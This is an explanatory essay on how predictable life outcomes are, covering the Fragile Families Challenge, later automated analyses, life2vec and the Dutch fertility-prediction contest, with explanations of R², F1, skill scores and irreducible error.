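# How predictable are lives and social outcomes, and what that means for steering them

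## What does it mean to predict a life, and how is the prediction scored?

Predicting a life outcome means using information recorded earlier to estimate a later fact about a person, such as their school grades, an eviction or the birth of a child. Doctors do this with patients, banks with borrowers and judges with people awaiting trial, and social scientists have run large contests to test how well statistical models can do it. In related work on markets, researchers study whether anyone could have known in advance which song or product would become popular. Accuracy has mostly been poor, which raises the question of how far an adviser, human or AI, can bring about a chosen result if nobody can foresee how a life or a market will turn out.

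Predicting what will happen, predicting what an action will change, and correcting course are three separate abilities that are easy to confuse. A doctor may have no idea which of her patients will have a stroke. She can still prescribe well if she knows that a certain drug makes strokes rarer, and if she can measure a patient's blood pressure next month and adjust the dose.

### The task

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) defines a life outcome prediction task by its features (the recorded facts about a person and their surroundings), its outcome, and the process that produces the training sample (the cases with known outcomes from which a model learns). The time horizon is the gap between the last recorded feature and the outcome. In the task the paper examines, the outcome was a child's average grade at age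 15, on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00. The features were 12,942 survey variables gathered between birth and age 9, the training sample held 2,121 cases, and the horizon was six years.

Changing any of these makes it a different task, perhaps a much easier one. Whether a child fails may be more or less predictable than the child's exact grade average, and next week's grades are presumably more predictable than grades six years away. So "how predictable is a life?" has no answer until they are all specified. The task doesn't restrict the method of prediction, so a social worker's judgement counts as an attempt just as a neural network's output does.

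A model with thousands of features and only a couple of thousand cases can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns in them. Researchers therefore keep some cases, called holdout data, out of model building and use them only for scoring. The grades task comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for the same American families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Teams received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers split the other half between a public leaderboard and a holdout set whose scores nobody, including the organisers, saw until the end. Having age-15 outcomes to train on made the task a little easier than real forecasting, because an agency making predictions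 about a nine-year-old today has no such outcomes from that child's own cohort.

A model's score on holdout data can still be too high if researchers used those data to choose the model. When they compare thousands of models on the same cases, the one that scores best will lead partly by luck. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, so they chose the best one on one portion of the data and scored it on another.

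### Reading R²

For grades, incomes and other quantities the usual score is R², calculated on the new cases:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. The fraction compares the model's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. Perfect predictions score 1. A model that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0, which happens fairly often on new cases.

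Because R² is based on squared errors, it is larger than the proportional reduction in the typical error. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so that guessing the average gives a typical (root mean squared) error of 1. The typical error with a model is then √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.2, roughly that of the best predictions of grades in the Challenge, reduces the error to about 0.89. An R² of 0.05 reduces it to about 0.97, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice. A model needs an R² of 0.75 to halve the typical error.

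With yes-or-no outcomes, the model gives a probability, and R² compares it with what happened, coded as 1 or 0. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that this makes R² values hard to compare between common and rare events in the Challenge, where 21% of caregivers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of families had been evicted. A model can score low on a rare event and still be useful. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, and a model correctly identifies a tenth of families whose risk is 30%, leaving the rest at about 3%. Its R² is only 0.11, but knowing which families have nine times the risk of the others would be useful to a housing charity.

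### F1 and the choice of threshold

Sometimes the model has to commit itself and flag people. Two questions then matter: how many of the flagged people went on to have the event (precision), and how many of the people who had the event were among those flagged (recall). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, used the F1 score to judge a Dutch contest to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model built on population registers had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, so its F1 score was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64), or 0.59. Of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The model would find 96 of them and miss 54, and it would wrongly flag nearly 80 others.

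Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low when either precision or recall is low. Flagging all 1,000 people gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.15, so the F1 is only 0.26. Flagging everyone scores higher when the event is more common. At 22%, the share of births in the contest's survey data, the F1 is 0.36. F1 values from groups with different rates of the event are therefore not directly comparable.

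The score also depends on the probability at which a model starts flagging people. Sivak and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression on age, gender, children, partnership and education. On the register data, the regression scored 0.19, less than flagging everybody would. This is probably because it flagged only people with a predicted probability above one half, and few people reach that threshold when only 15% have a child. Several teams had tuned their thresholds to maximise F1. The best model scored three times as high as the regression, but some of that lead must come from the threshold rather than from better estimates of who will have children.

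### Skill

Comparison with a simple rival is the idea behind skill, which Cantrell and colleagues borrow from weather forecasting. Meteorologists ask how much a complex model improves on assuming that tomorrow will be like today, or like the historical average for the date. For life outcomes, Cantrell and colleagues subtract the R² of a benchmark from the R² of the winning model. (R² is itself a kind of skill score, with the dullest possible benchmark, the average.)

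The skill score depends heavily on the benchmark being subtracted. Cantrell and colleagues used a regression on one automatically chosen feature. For a teenager's measured height at 15, that feature was the child's sex, and the benchmark scored 0.33 against 0.62 for the winning model, so the skill was an impressive 0.29. But when they added a second feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-feature model also scored 0.62. The winning model was accurate because tall children become tall teenagers, and its elaborate procedure found almost nothing more.

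### What the error is made of

A low score can mean that the model is bad or that no model could do well with those data. Lundberg and colleagues separate these possibilities by considering people who have the same values on every recorded feature. Any prediction rule has to give these people the same prediction, and the one that minimizes squared error is their average outcome.

Imagine that a group of identical-looking children ends up, in equal numbers, with grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their average is 3.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them leaves a mean squared error of 0.625, and no rule that uses only those features can get lower. This is irreducible error. Now suppose the model has learned the wrong value and predicts 2.6. The mean squared error rises to 0.785, and the extra 0.16 is exactly the square of the 0.4 by which the model missed the group's average. This is learning error.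 Averaged over everyone, with X for the features, Y for the outcome and f for the learned rule:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the expected squared error, and the two terms on the right are irreducible error and learning error, in that order. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, derives this by adding and subtracting the group average inside the square and multiplying out. That produces the two terms and a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a group's average cancel within the group.

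Irreducible error puts a ceiling on R². If an outcome has a variance of 1 and the irreducible error is 0.7, no method using those features can beat an R² of 0.3 on average. The score alone doesn't show where the ceiling is. An R² of 0.2 leaves 0.8 of the variance as error, and we need other evidence to tell how much of that a better model could remove.

Lundberg and colleagues call error "irreducible" if one can reduce it only "by changing the task", for instance by recording more features. The word is slightly misleading because it sounds like a claim about nature. Two children who look identical in a survey might look quite different to a neighbour. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that extra features can turn apparent randomness into something a model could learn, though the model will then need more data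 to learn it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random to anyone at the table but determined for someone with enough microscopic information about the throw.

The kind of extra data matters as well as the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a hidden fact about which the training data carry no information, however large the sample, though one observation from another source would reveal it. In the same way, ten million more families answering an old questionnaire would not reveal what it left out. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they treat as chance in conception and pregnancy may be missing knowledge. But filling that gap would take data on individual cycles and cells that nobody is likely to have, so for an adviser working with real records it is close enough to chance.

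### Individuals and averages

Researchers can still know a great deal about groups. Suppose the average outcomes of two groups of 1,000 people differ by 0.3, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so the gap is almost certainly real. But predicting a person's outcome from their group gives an R² of only 0.02, and if the outcomes follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group has a higher outcome than a random member of the lower group only 58% of the time.

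People confuse the precision of an estimated average with the spread of individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments on how readers interpret scientific findings. The results suggest that the usual emphasis on precision over spread can cause sizeable misperceptions, even among experts. The distinction matters for advice because a ministry that wants a lower dropout rate needs to change the average, while a parent cares about one child.

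Averages can still be hard to predict. They are steady because individual deviations cancel out, which happens only if the deviations are largely independent. When people copy one another, a small early accident can push thousands of them in the same direction, and the total may be as hard to predict as any single choice.

### Having an effect and steering

An adviser can change what happens without steering it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic could send drivers onto another road and cause a jam there that nobody intended. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure such influence by how far, on average, a firm's most powerful available action would shift its users' data from what they would otherwise have been.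 This measure suits a competition regulator because estimating it doesn't require knowing the firm's goal or whether the firm achieves it. For the same reason, a platform could score highly by shifting its users' data in various directions that serve no purpose of its own.

For an adviser, steering means choosing actions so that outcomes move towards a chosen goal. We can test for it by giving the same adviser the opposite goal, changing nothing else, and checking whether outcomes follow. Suppose people save 100 euros a month without advice and 120 with an adviser whose goal is to raise saving. If they also save 120 when the adviser's goal is to lower saving, perhaps because any conversation about money makes people save, then the adviser has an effect of 20 euros but isn't steering. If they instead save 90 under the opposite goal, the outcome has followed the goal, by a margin of 30 euros.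 Savings vary for many other reasons, so a single client who saved more proves nothing. The test needs to assign many people at random to one goal or the other and compare their average savings.

Research on AI agents has produced similar tests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates incidental from directed influence by whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. This test is not quite enough for an adviser, who could adapt their advice intelligently and still be ignored by every client. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closer to reversing the goal, because it examines whether a decision procedure's choices change when its inputs are swapped. Its criterion is looser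 than the reversal test, though, since it admits a procedure that picks at random among the available outcomes. Such a procedure would fail the reversal test because its results are the same under either goal.

A small difference between two averages is enough to pass the test. Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes a system that meets a much stronger condition: it moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances along the way. Even this need not involve foresight. If someone turns a thermostat down from 25 degrees to 15, the room gets colder, though the device has no forecast of the weather. It works because it keeps measuring the temperature and the heater has a reliable effect on the room. An adviser to a person or a market may have neither continual measurements nor a reliable way to influence the outcome.

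## How well could hundreds of models predict the lives of the same families?

The Fragile Families Challenge drew its data from a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the mothers and fathers at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. By age 9, they were also questioning the child and the child's teacher. On home visits they gave vocabulary and reading tests, measured height and weight, and noted the condition of the home and neighbourhood. For the Challenge, Salganik and colleagues assembled 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, leaving out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. About 73% of the cells in the table were empty, partly because families missed interviews and partly because earlier answers made some later questions irrelevant.

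The teams had to predict six facts about these families when the child was 15. Two were the child's average grade in four school subjects and "grit", a score for perseverance based on four questionnaire items. Two were whether the household had been evicted and how much material hardship it had faced, measured as the share of 11 problems (such as going hungry or falling behind on the rent) it had experienced in the past year. The last two were whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. All six relied only on what the teenager or caregiver reported, so the data could include errors, such as a misremembered grade, that no model could predict.

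Half of the families (2,121) went into the training data, 530 into the leaderboard set and 1,591 into the holdout set. The usable numbers were smaller because many families had gaps in their answers from when the child was 15. The training data contained a grade average for only 1,165 children.

The contest ran from March to August 2017. Of the 457 researchers who applied, many worked together, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. They could use any technique, but everyone predicted the same outcomes from the same data, and the organisers scored all the entries in the same way. Machine-learning researchers call this the common task method. It makes a poor result more believable, because a single laboratory might fail through its own mistakes. Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, adds that teams working alone would probably never have published results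 like these.

### The scores

The best submissions that Salganik and colleagues received had an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for both eviction and job training, and 0.03 for layoffs.

Guessing the average for every child gives a typical error of about 0.65 grade points, and the best submission reduced it to about 0.59. The winning entry for hardship improved on guessing the average by slightly more. Stanescu, Wang and Yamauchi describe their method in *Using LASSO to Assist Imputation and Predict Child Well-being*. They ran a form of regression that discards weak variables, used a statistical method to fill in missing answers, and then ran the same regression again. Their mean squared error was 0.019, against about 0.025 for guessing the average. This reduces the typical error from about 1.7 to about 1.5 of the 11 problems on the list.

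The team that won the contests for grades, grit and layoffs expanded the data to more than 20,000 features (*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*, 2018). The published version, *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019), reports that the team's predictions were at most 20% better than predicting the average of the training data.

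Salganik and colleagues compared the submissions with a simple regression on four variables picked by an expert on such families. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best submissions predicted only slightly better than this benchmark, and many others did worse.

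It is not very surprising that thousands of extra variables helped so little. Grades were known for only 1,165 children, and many variables will appear related to grades by chance. Even if none of the 12,942 variables had anything to do with grades, about 650 of them would still pass the usual 5% test for a correlation. The safest way for a modeller to avoid being misled is to give most variables very little weight. The four-variable regression avoided this problem because the expert had already discarded the other variables.

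### Why the submissions resembled one another

The teams used very different techniques but made much the same predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to what actually happened.

Part of this follows from the low scores. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1, and two models each have an R² of 0.2. Suppose also that both are well calibrated, meaning that the children for whom a model predicts a certain grade do average that grade. The predictions of each model then have a variance of only 0.2, because a model with little to go on has to keep its predictions near the average. The mean squared distance from either model to the truth is 0.8. The mean squared distance between the models is

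0.2 + 0.2 − 2c

where c is the covariance of their predictions. Even if the two models had nothing in common, so that c was 0, the distance between them would be 0.4, half their distance from the truth. Weak models bunch together around the average while real lives spread out.

Salganik and colleagues got a better clue by combining the teams' predictions, which gained nothing substantial. If the two models in the example had picked up unrelated information, averaging their predictions would raise R² from 0.2 to 0.3. So the teams must have found largely the same signal, and another technique of the same general kind seems unlikely to have found much else in those data.

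The teams also made their errors on the same families. Every team predicted most families well and missed a few badly. The size of the error depended heavily on the family and hardly changed with the team's method. Garip finds this curious and asks whether the surveys leave out something essential about some families.

The pattern would appear even if these families were not unusual, though they may be. Only about 6% of the families were evicted. A model that gives a family a 6% chance of eviction has a squared error of 0.004 if the family keeps its home and 0.88 if it doesn't. Since no team could tell in advance which families would be evicted, every team gave nearly all of them a low chance and was badly wrong about the same ones, those that lost their homes. The errors for grades follow the same pattern and are largest for children whose grades were unusually high or low. The error maps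 therefore can't be used to tell whether a family had a hidden but discoverable difference or bad luck. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to look for such differences.

### From six outcomes to 484

The organisers had picked only six outcomes, partly for variety, and the same survey might have contained untested outcomes that a model could predict very well. Cantrell and colleagues, a group that includes Salganik, looked for them. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main age-15 file, added 43 composite measures, and dropped 1,175 that made poor targets, such as follow-up questions that only some families had to answer. That left 484 outcomes, from household income to whether the teenager ate breakfast on school days.

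The researchers automated the rest. For each outcome, their software tried two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of selecting between 1 and 50 features, and 17 types of model, including penalised regressions, decision trees and neural networks, each with many settings. This produced up to 15,160 models per outcome. The researchers also spent hundreds of hours cleaning the data, which to their knowledge was far more than any Challenge team spent.

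The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes it was zero or below. The median skill, measured against a regression on one automatically chosen feature, was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06.

Five of the six Challenge outcomes were also among the 484, and for all five the best Challenge score fell within the automated procedure's margin of error. This is some evidence that the automated procedure does not do much worse than a team that spends months on one outcome. The best Challenge scores were slightly higher in four of the five cases, but the Challenge teams had somewhat more families to train on, and the organisers picked each winner on the same holdout data that supplied its score, which slightly inflates the winning score.

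These medians describe a questionnaire as much as they describe lives. The 484 outcomes include an interviewer's opinion of whether the home was dark inside and whether the teenager seemed nervous, which few people would expect a survey from six years earlier to foretell. A questionnaire with different items would have had a different median. The individual outcomes are more informative:

| Outcome at age 15 | R², winning model | R², one feature |
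|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height, measured | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's body mass index, measured | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Teenager ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Material hardship in the past year | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Grade average | 0.17 | 0.07 |
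| Teenager ever took honours courses | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Most of the best-predicted outcomes change slowly. Heavy children tend to become heavy teenagers, and parents who are still married after nine years usually stay married for another six. Income is the clearest case, because one feature, presumably an earlier report of income, predicted it as well as the full model did. The model could predict which households would be well off, but its other features added nothing about which households' incomes would rise or fall. An adviser is usually more interested in those changes. Grades are a partial exception, since the winning model scored 0.17 against 0.07 for a single feature. Nobody had asked about a grade average at age 9 or earlier, so the model had no previous value to use and had to combine several weaker predictors.

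Parents were easier to predict than their children. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, and those that concerned only the teenager had a median of 0.02. A randomly chosen parent outcome would be more predictable than a randomly chosen teenager outcome 72% of the time. Cantrell and colleagues found the same gap among outcomes with an earlier measurement and among those without one, so it doesn't seem to arise just because the survey had asked parents the same questions in earlier rounds, when the children were too young to be asked about topics such as dating. Adults' lives may be more settled, but the study can't separate this from other differences between parents and teenagers.

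The models also predicted outcomes reported by the caregiver better (median 0.09) than those reported by the teenager (median 0.01). Some of this difference may reflect habits of answering. A mother who describes herself as worn out in one interview may do so again in the next, whatever has happened in between, so a model could predict her answer without predicting how her life had gone.

All these figures are provisional because they come from only half the sample, the 2,121 families that served as training data in the Challenge. Cantrell and colleagues have deliberately not yet used the other half. After reviewers and editors comment, the researchers will finalize the procedure, run it once on the unused families and, if the results are similar, repeat the analysis on everyone and publish those numbers. Training on twice as many families might raise the scores somewhat, but the data will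 still come from the same survey of the same generation.

### Are lives unpredictable, then?

Salganik and colleagues wrote that they had measured predictability in one setting only, and they didn't conclude that lives are unpredictable in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, examine what that broader conclusion would need. They use a method from educational testing, where an examiner who wants to infer a pupil's ability from a test score has to state the assumptions that link the two and find evidence for each. They break the inference from "these models scored badly" to "life outcomes are unpredictable" into several smaller ones.

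We can be confident that the models would also do badly on new families of the same kind, because the contestants could not have seen the holdout outcomes. The ranking of the teams is less certain. When the organisers redrew the holdout sample at random, the top entry for grades changed more than half the time. But every entry scored low, so the ranking hardly matters here.

Generalizing to other outcomes and other people is harder to justify. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite low accuracy in predicting reoffending, death and long-term unemployment, which supports the pessimists. But they also cite high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out, and an R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties, although total income and employment were hard to predict in the same research. The Challenge families were poorer than Americans in general and probably had less stable lives,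 and fifteen is a volatile age. "Life outcomes" may be too mixed a category to have one level of predictability, since it includes both a teenager's height and a mother's layoff.

Six years is also a long time to predict ahead. Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often use models that predict only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for unexpected events to change the outcome. Those agencies tend to have records on far more people but know less about each of them. Their models also have to be trained on one generation and work on the next, when the old patterns may no longer hold, a problem that both studies avoided. The scores from this survey could therefore be either lower or higher than what an agency would get.

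The weakest step is inferring from these models' poor scores that no possible model could do well. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that this would require a wide variety of models, enough training cases for the best of them to come near the best possible rule, and a record of everything relevant. The Challenge had a wide variety of models, at least by the standards of 2017, but 2,121 training families are very few for 12,942 variables. The agreement between teams doesn't make up for this shortage, because they all learned from the same families. The poor scores show only that nobody managed to predict grades well with this much data, although a good score would have proved that grades are predictable. The natural test is to try larger datasets and newer kinds of model.

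The record was also incomplete, because the organisers had left out genetic and geographic information and the survey had never asked about many other things. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in an announcement by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

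Errors in how teenagers describe their lives also make those lives look less predictable than they are. The R² for body mass index was 0.59 when staff measured the teenagers' height and weight at home, but 0.42 when the teenagers reported their own, because the reports were less accurate. This comparison is rough, since the home visits may have covered a different set of families. Answers about perseverance or closeness to one's mother may be even less accurate, since they are harder to check than body weight. Composite scales, which average several answers so that random errors partly cancel, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

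Freiesleben and Zezulka settle on a narrower claim, which the evidence does support. Models can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but with the data researchers and agencies typically have, overall accuracy is very likely to be low, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. Simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones.

An agency deciding whether to use such a model, such as a child-protection office, can act on the narrow claim without knowing whether the error is irreducible in principle. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the purpose, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any improvement is worth the cost. But an agency that overestimates how predictable lives are will trust its risk scores too much and send help to the wrong families, while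 one that underestimates it may give up a tool that would have made its decisions more consistent.

### Understanding without prediction

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles based on the Fragile Families data and had presumably learned something about how children grow up. Yet no one could use the same data to accurately predict how a particular child would turn out. Salganik and colleagues call this the understanding/prediction paradox and suggest three ways to resolve it.

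The harshest response is to accept that the understanding was poor all along, as anyone who judges understanding by the ability to predict must. This view has some merit. If researchers claim that some feature of family life is a major influence on children's grades, then knowing about that feature ought to improve the forecasts noticeably, and hardly any feature did.

The existing theories may also be correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why outcomes should be hard to predict even with good data. Meteorologists can explain why a forecast gets worse with every extra day, so nobody takes a failed three-week forecast as proof that they don't understand storms. Economists can explain why share prices are hard to forecast. Sociologists studying the life course had no comparable explanation when the Challenge results came in.

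One can also deny that prediction is the right test. A researcher can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth. Garip gives the effect of education on earnings as another example. She argues that even perfect forecasts would not be enough, because we would still want to know what produces the outcomes and what would happen if someone intervened.

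This last answer seems strongest for knowledge about causes, which is what an adviser most needs. A large experiment could show that tutoring raises average grades, even if knowing which children were tutored hardly improved the forecast for any one child. The answer does less to defend the many claims that rest only on correlations in survey data, which are open to the first objection.

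## Do larger datasets and newer AI models predict lives better?

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge trained their models on 2,121 families, using the software available in 2017. Researchers have since trained models on the records of whole countries. Some of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and some are language models that take a description of a person's life as text. Accuracy has improved on some tasks, but by less than the growth in data might suggest. In the best direct comparison so far, a few survey questions about people's plans helped prediction about as much as data on several million more people.

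### Lives as sequences of events

The best-known of the new models is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues built from Danish national registers in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). The registers record each resident's pay, job, industry, working hours, municipality and any hospital diagnoses. For a conventional model, a researcher would have to reduce all this to one row of a table, with columns such as average income. Savcisens and colleagues instead kept the records in order and turned each one into a short "sentence" of codes. One code stands for a type of job, another for a diagnosis, and another for one of 100 levels of income. Each sentence also includes the person's age and the number of days since the start of 2008.

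The researchers trained the network in two stages. In the first, they hid some of the codes in each life and trained the network to fill them in from the rest. They also swapped some events around and trained it to detect the change. The training data didn't include the meaning of the income codes, yet the network arranged all 100 in the right order, presumably because people on neighbouring incomes lead similar lives. In the second stage, the researchers trained the network to predict one particular outcome.

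The main outcome was whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016. The researchers scored the predictions with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and what happened. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11% better than the other models they tried.

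Savcisens and colleagues' conclusion that accurate predictions about individuals are possible seems too strong. The best register model in the Dutch contest to predict births had a coefficient of 0.52, and 45% of the people it predicted would have a child did not. The two models predict very different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but the 0.41 scored by Savcisens and colleagues' model leaves a lot of room for error.

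The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives further reasons for caution. Because the researchers resampled their data to make deaths and survivals about equally common, the model's raw output would greatly overstate most people's risk. The model also detected fewer of the deaths that came later in the four-year period. The researchers rule out using it to judge individuals. They examined five people who had died although the model placed them among those at lowest risk. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

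In the study, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more kinds of records, and details about a person's employer made a large difference. But the study doesn't show that a transformer is needed to use such data, because the researchers compared the transformer only with life tables, a logistic regression and two other kinds of neural network. They did not test ensembles of decision trees, which often do best on tables of social data.

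### The Dutch birth contest

That comparison came from PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), a contest that Sivak and colleagues reported on in September 2026. Teams used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child in the next three years. In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a national survey panel that had over 30,000 variables but only 987 training cases with known outcomes. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers covering nearly 6 million people, about 4 million of them for training. The registers included incomes, jobs, homes, partners, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but the organisers withheld medical records because they considered them too sensitive.

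| Data and model | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: winning model | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Survey: stated plans only | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Survey: basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Registers: winning model | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Registers: transformer | 0.57 | – |
| Registers: language model | 0.57 | – |
| Registers: basic demographics | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The same team won both phases with boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees that each correct the errors of those before it. The team hand-picked variables it expected to matter for having children, 86 for the survey and about 100 for the registers.

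R² is the fairer measure of how much the winning models improved on predictions from basic demographics, because it doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging people. On the register data it rose from 0.15 to 0.35, a much bigger gain than elaborate models usually achieved on the Fragile Families data. Rich records can therefore add a good deal to a simple model.

The transformer worked much like life2vec. Its team trained it on about 19 million life sequences, which included events in the lives of parents and partners. It still scored slightly lower than the tree-based models. Combining the top register models didn't raise the score above 0.59. The five best models all wrongly predicted no child for the same 21% of people who had one.

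Some of those people may have been too far from having a child when the data ended. The winning register model was best at finding births in early 2021, when many of the women must already have been pregnant at the end of 2020. Its success rate fell steeply over the following months, then more slowly. A model given the records of a couple who have just moved in together and bought a larger house may be detecting that they have already decided to have a child.

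### Four million people or a few good questions

The survey model's higher F1 partly reflects the larger share of people in its data who had a child. Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by adding missing outcomes to the training data and removing some of the parents from the test data. The survey model's score fell to 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to show that it predicts better. When they tested both models on the survey's holdout group, the mean squared error was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model. The survey model may have had a slight advantage because it was trained on people from the same panel, but there were fewer than 2,000 of them.

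Much of its strength came from asking whether people expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression on those two answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the researchers removed all questions about such plans and retrained the winning model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Another strong model, which used every recent variable, fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so thousands of facts about people's work, health, values and relationships did not make up for the missing answers.

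People who said they hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within a year or two. Some may have had no partner yet, and others may have changed their minds or underestimated how long conception takes. Assuming that everyone would have a child when they hoped to scored slightly lower than a regression that estimated how often each answer came true.

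Training on more people improved predictions less than one might expect. The winning register model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on the full 4 million, but its score had nearly stopped rising by 100,000. The survey curve flattened at around 1,000 people, but it ends at 1,688, so it can't show what a survey of 50,000 would achieve. Each curve also describes a single model with a fairly short list of variables, and a model with more to learn might keep improving for longer.

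In one experiment, researchers added the register model's prediction for each person as a variable in a version of the survey model that had scored 0.63. The score didn't improve when the register model was trained on 500,000 people, using only variables that the survey also contained. It rose to 0.65 with the full 4 million people, and to 0.68 when the register model also used all the register variables. The survey's holdout group had only 395 people, about 88 of whom had a child, so a rise of 0.02 may depend on two or three people. The total gain of 0.05 is more believable, and it suggests that registers and surveys each contain information the other lacks.

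### How high could the score go?

Nobody can predict exactly when a couple will conceive. Sivak and colleagues used medical research to estimate how far this alone limits the score. They created an artificial population by copying the age, partnership status and plans of real women from the survey, and then simulated three years for each person:

1. Anyone with a partner and a wish for a child within three years tries to conceive the whole time.
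2. Each person receives a random level of fertility and a random age at which it ends, both drawn from published distributions. Together with age, these set the chance of conceiving each month.
3. Each pregnancy may end in a loss, with a probability that depends on age.
4. Nobody else has a child, except that some people with a partner have one because contraception fails.

They then fitted a regression to the simulated births, using only age, partnership and plans. Apart from chance, the simulated people differ only in these three things, so the remaining errors are due to chance alone.

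The highest possible F1 depends on the share of births attributed to failed contraception. If that share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. At 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fall to 0.86 and 0.88. The true figure is probably in between, since some unplanned births result from using contraception badly or not at all, which may be partly predictable.

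On these assumptions, chance in conception and pregnancy explains between a quarter and nearly 60% of the gap between the best survey score and a perfect one. For the registers, it explains only about 10 to 30% of the gap. The rest comes from missing data, imperfect methods and kinds of chance that the simulation leaves out.

When the winning survey model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time. This precision matches that of the simulated ideal model and is about as high as biology allows. But the survey model found only 66% of the people who had a child, whereas the ideal model would find between 83% and 98%.

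The ceiling may be too low, since medical or genetic data might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. Research on fertility treatment suggests that such data would not help much. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models that predict whether treatment will lead to a birth, reports that properly validated models reach an AUC of about 0.73. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who had the event above a random person who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Both winning models in PreFer reached 0.89. Clinics have detailed medical data, but all their patients are trying to have a child, whereas the Dutch models had the easier job of separating people who were trying from people who weren't.

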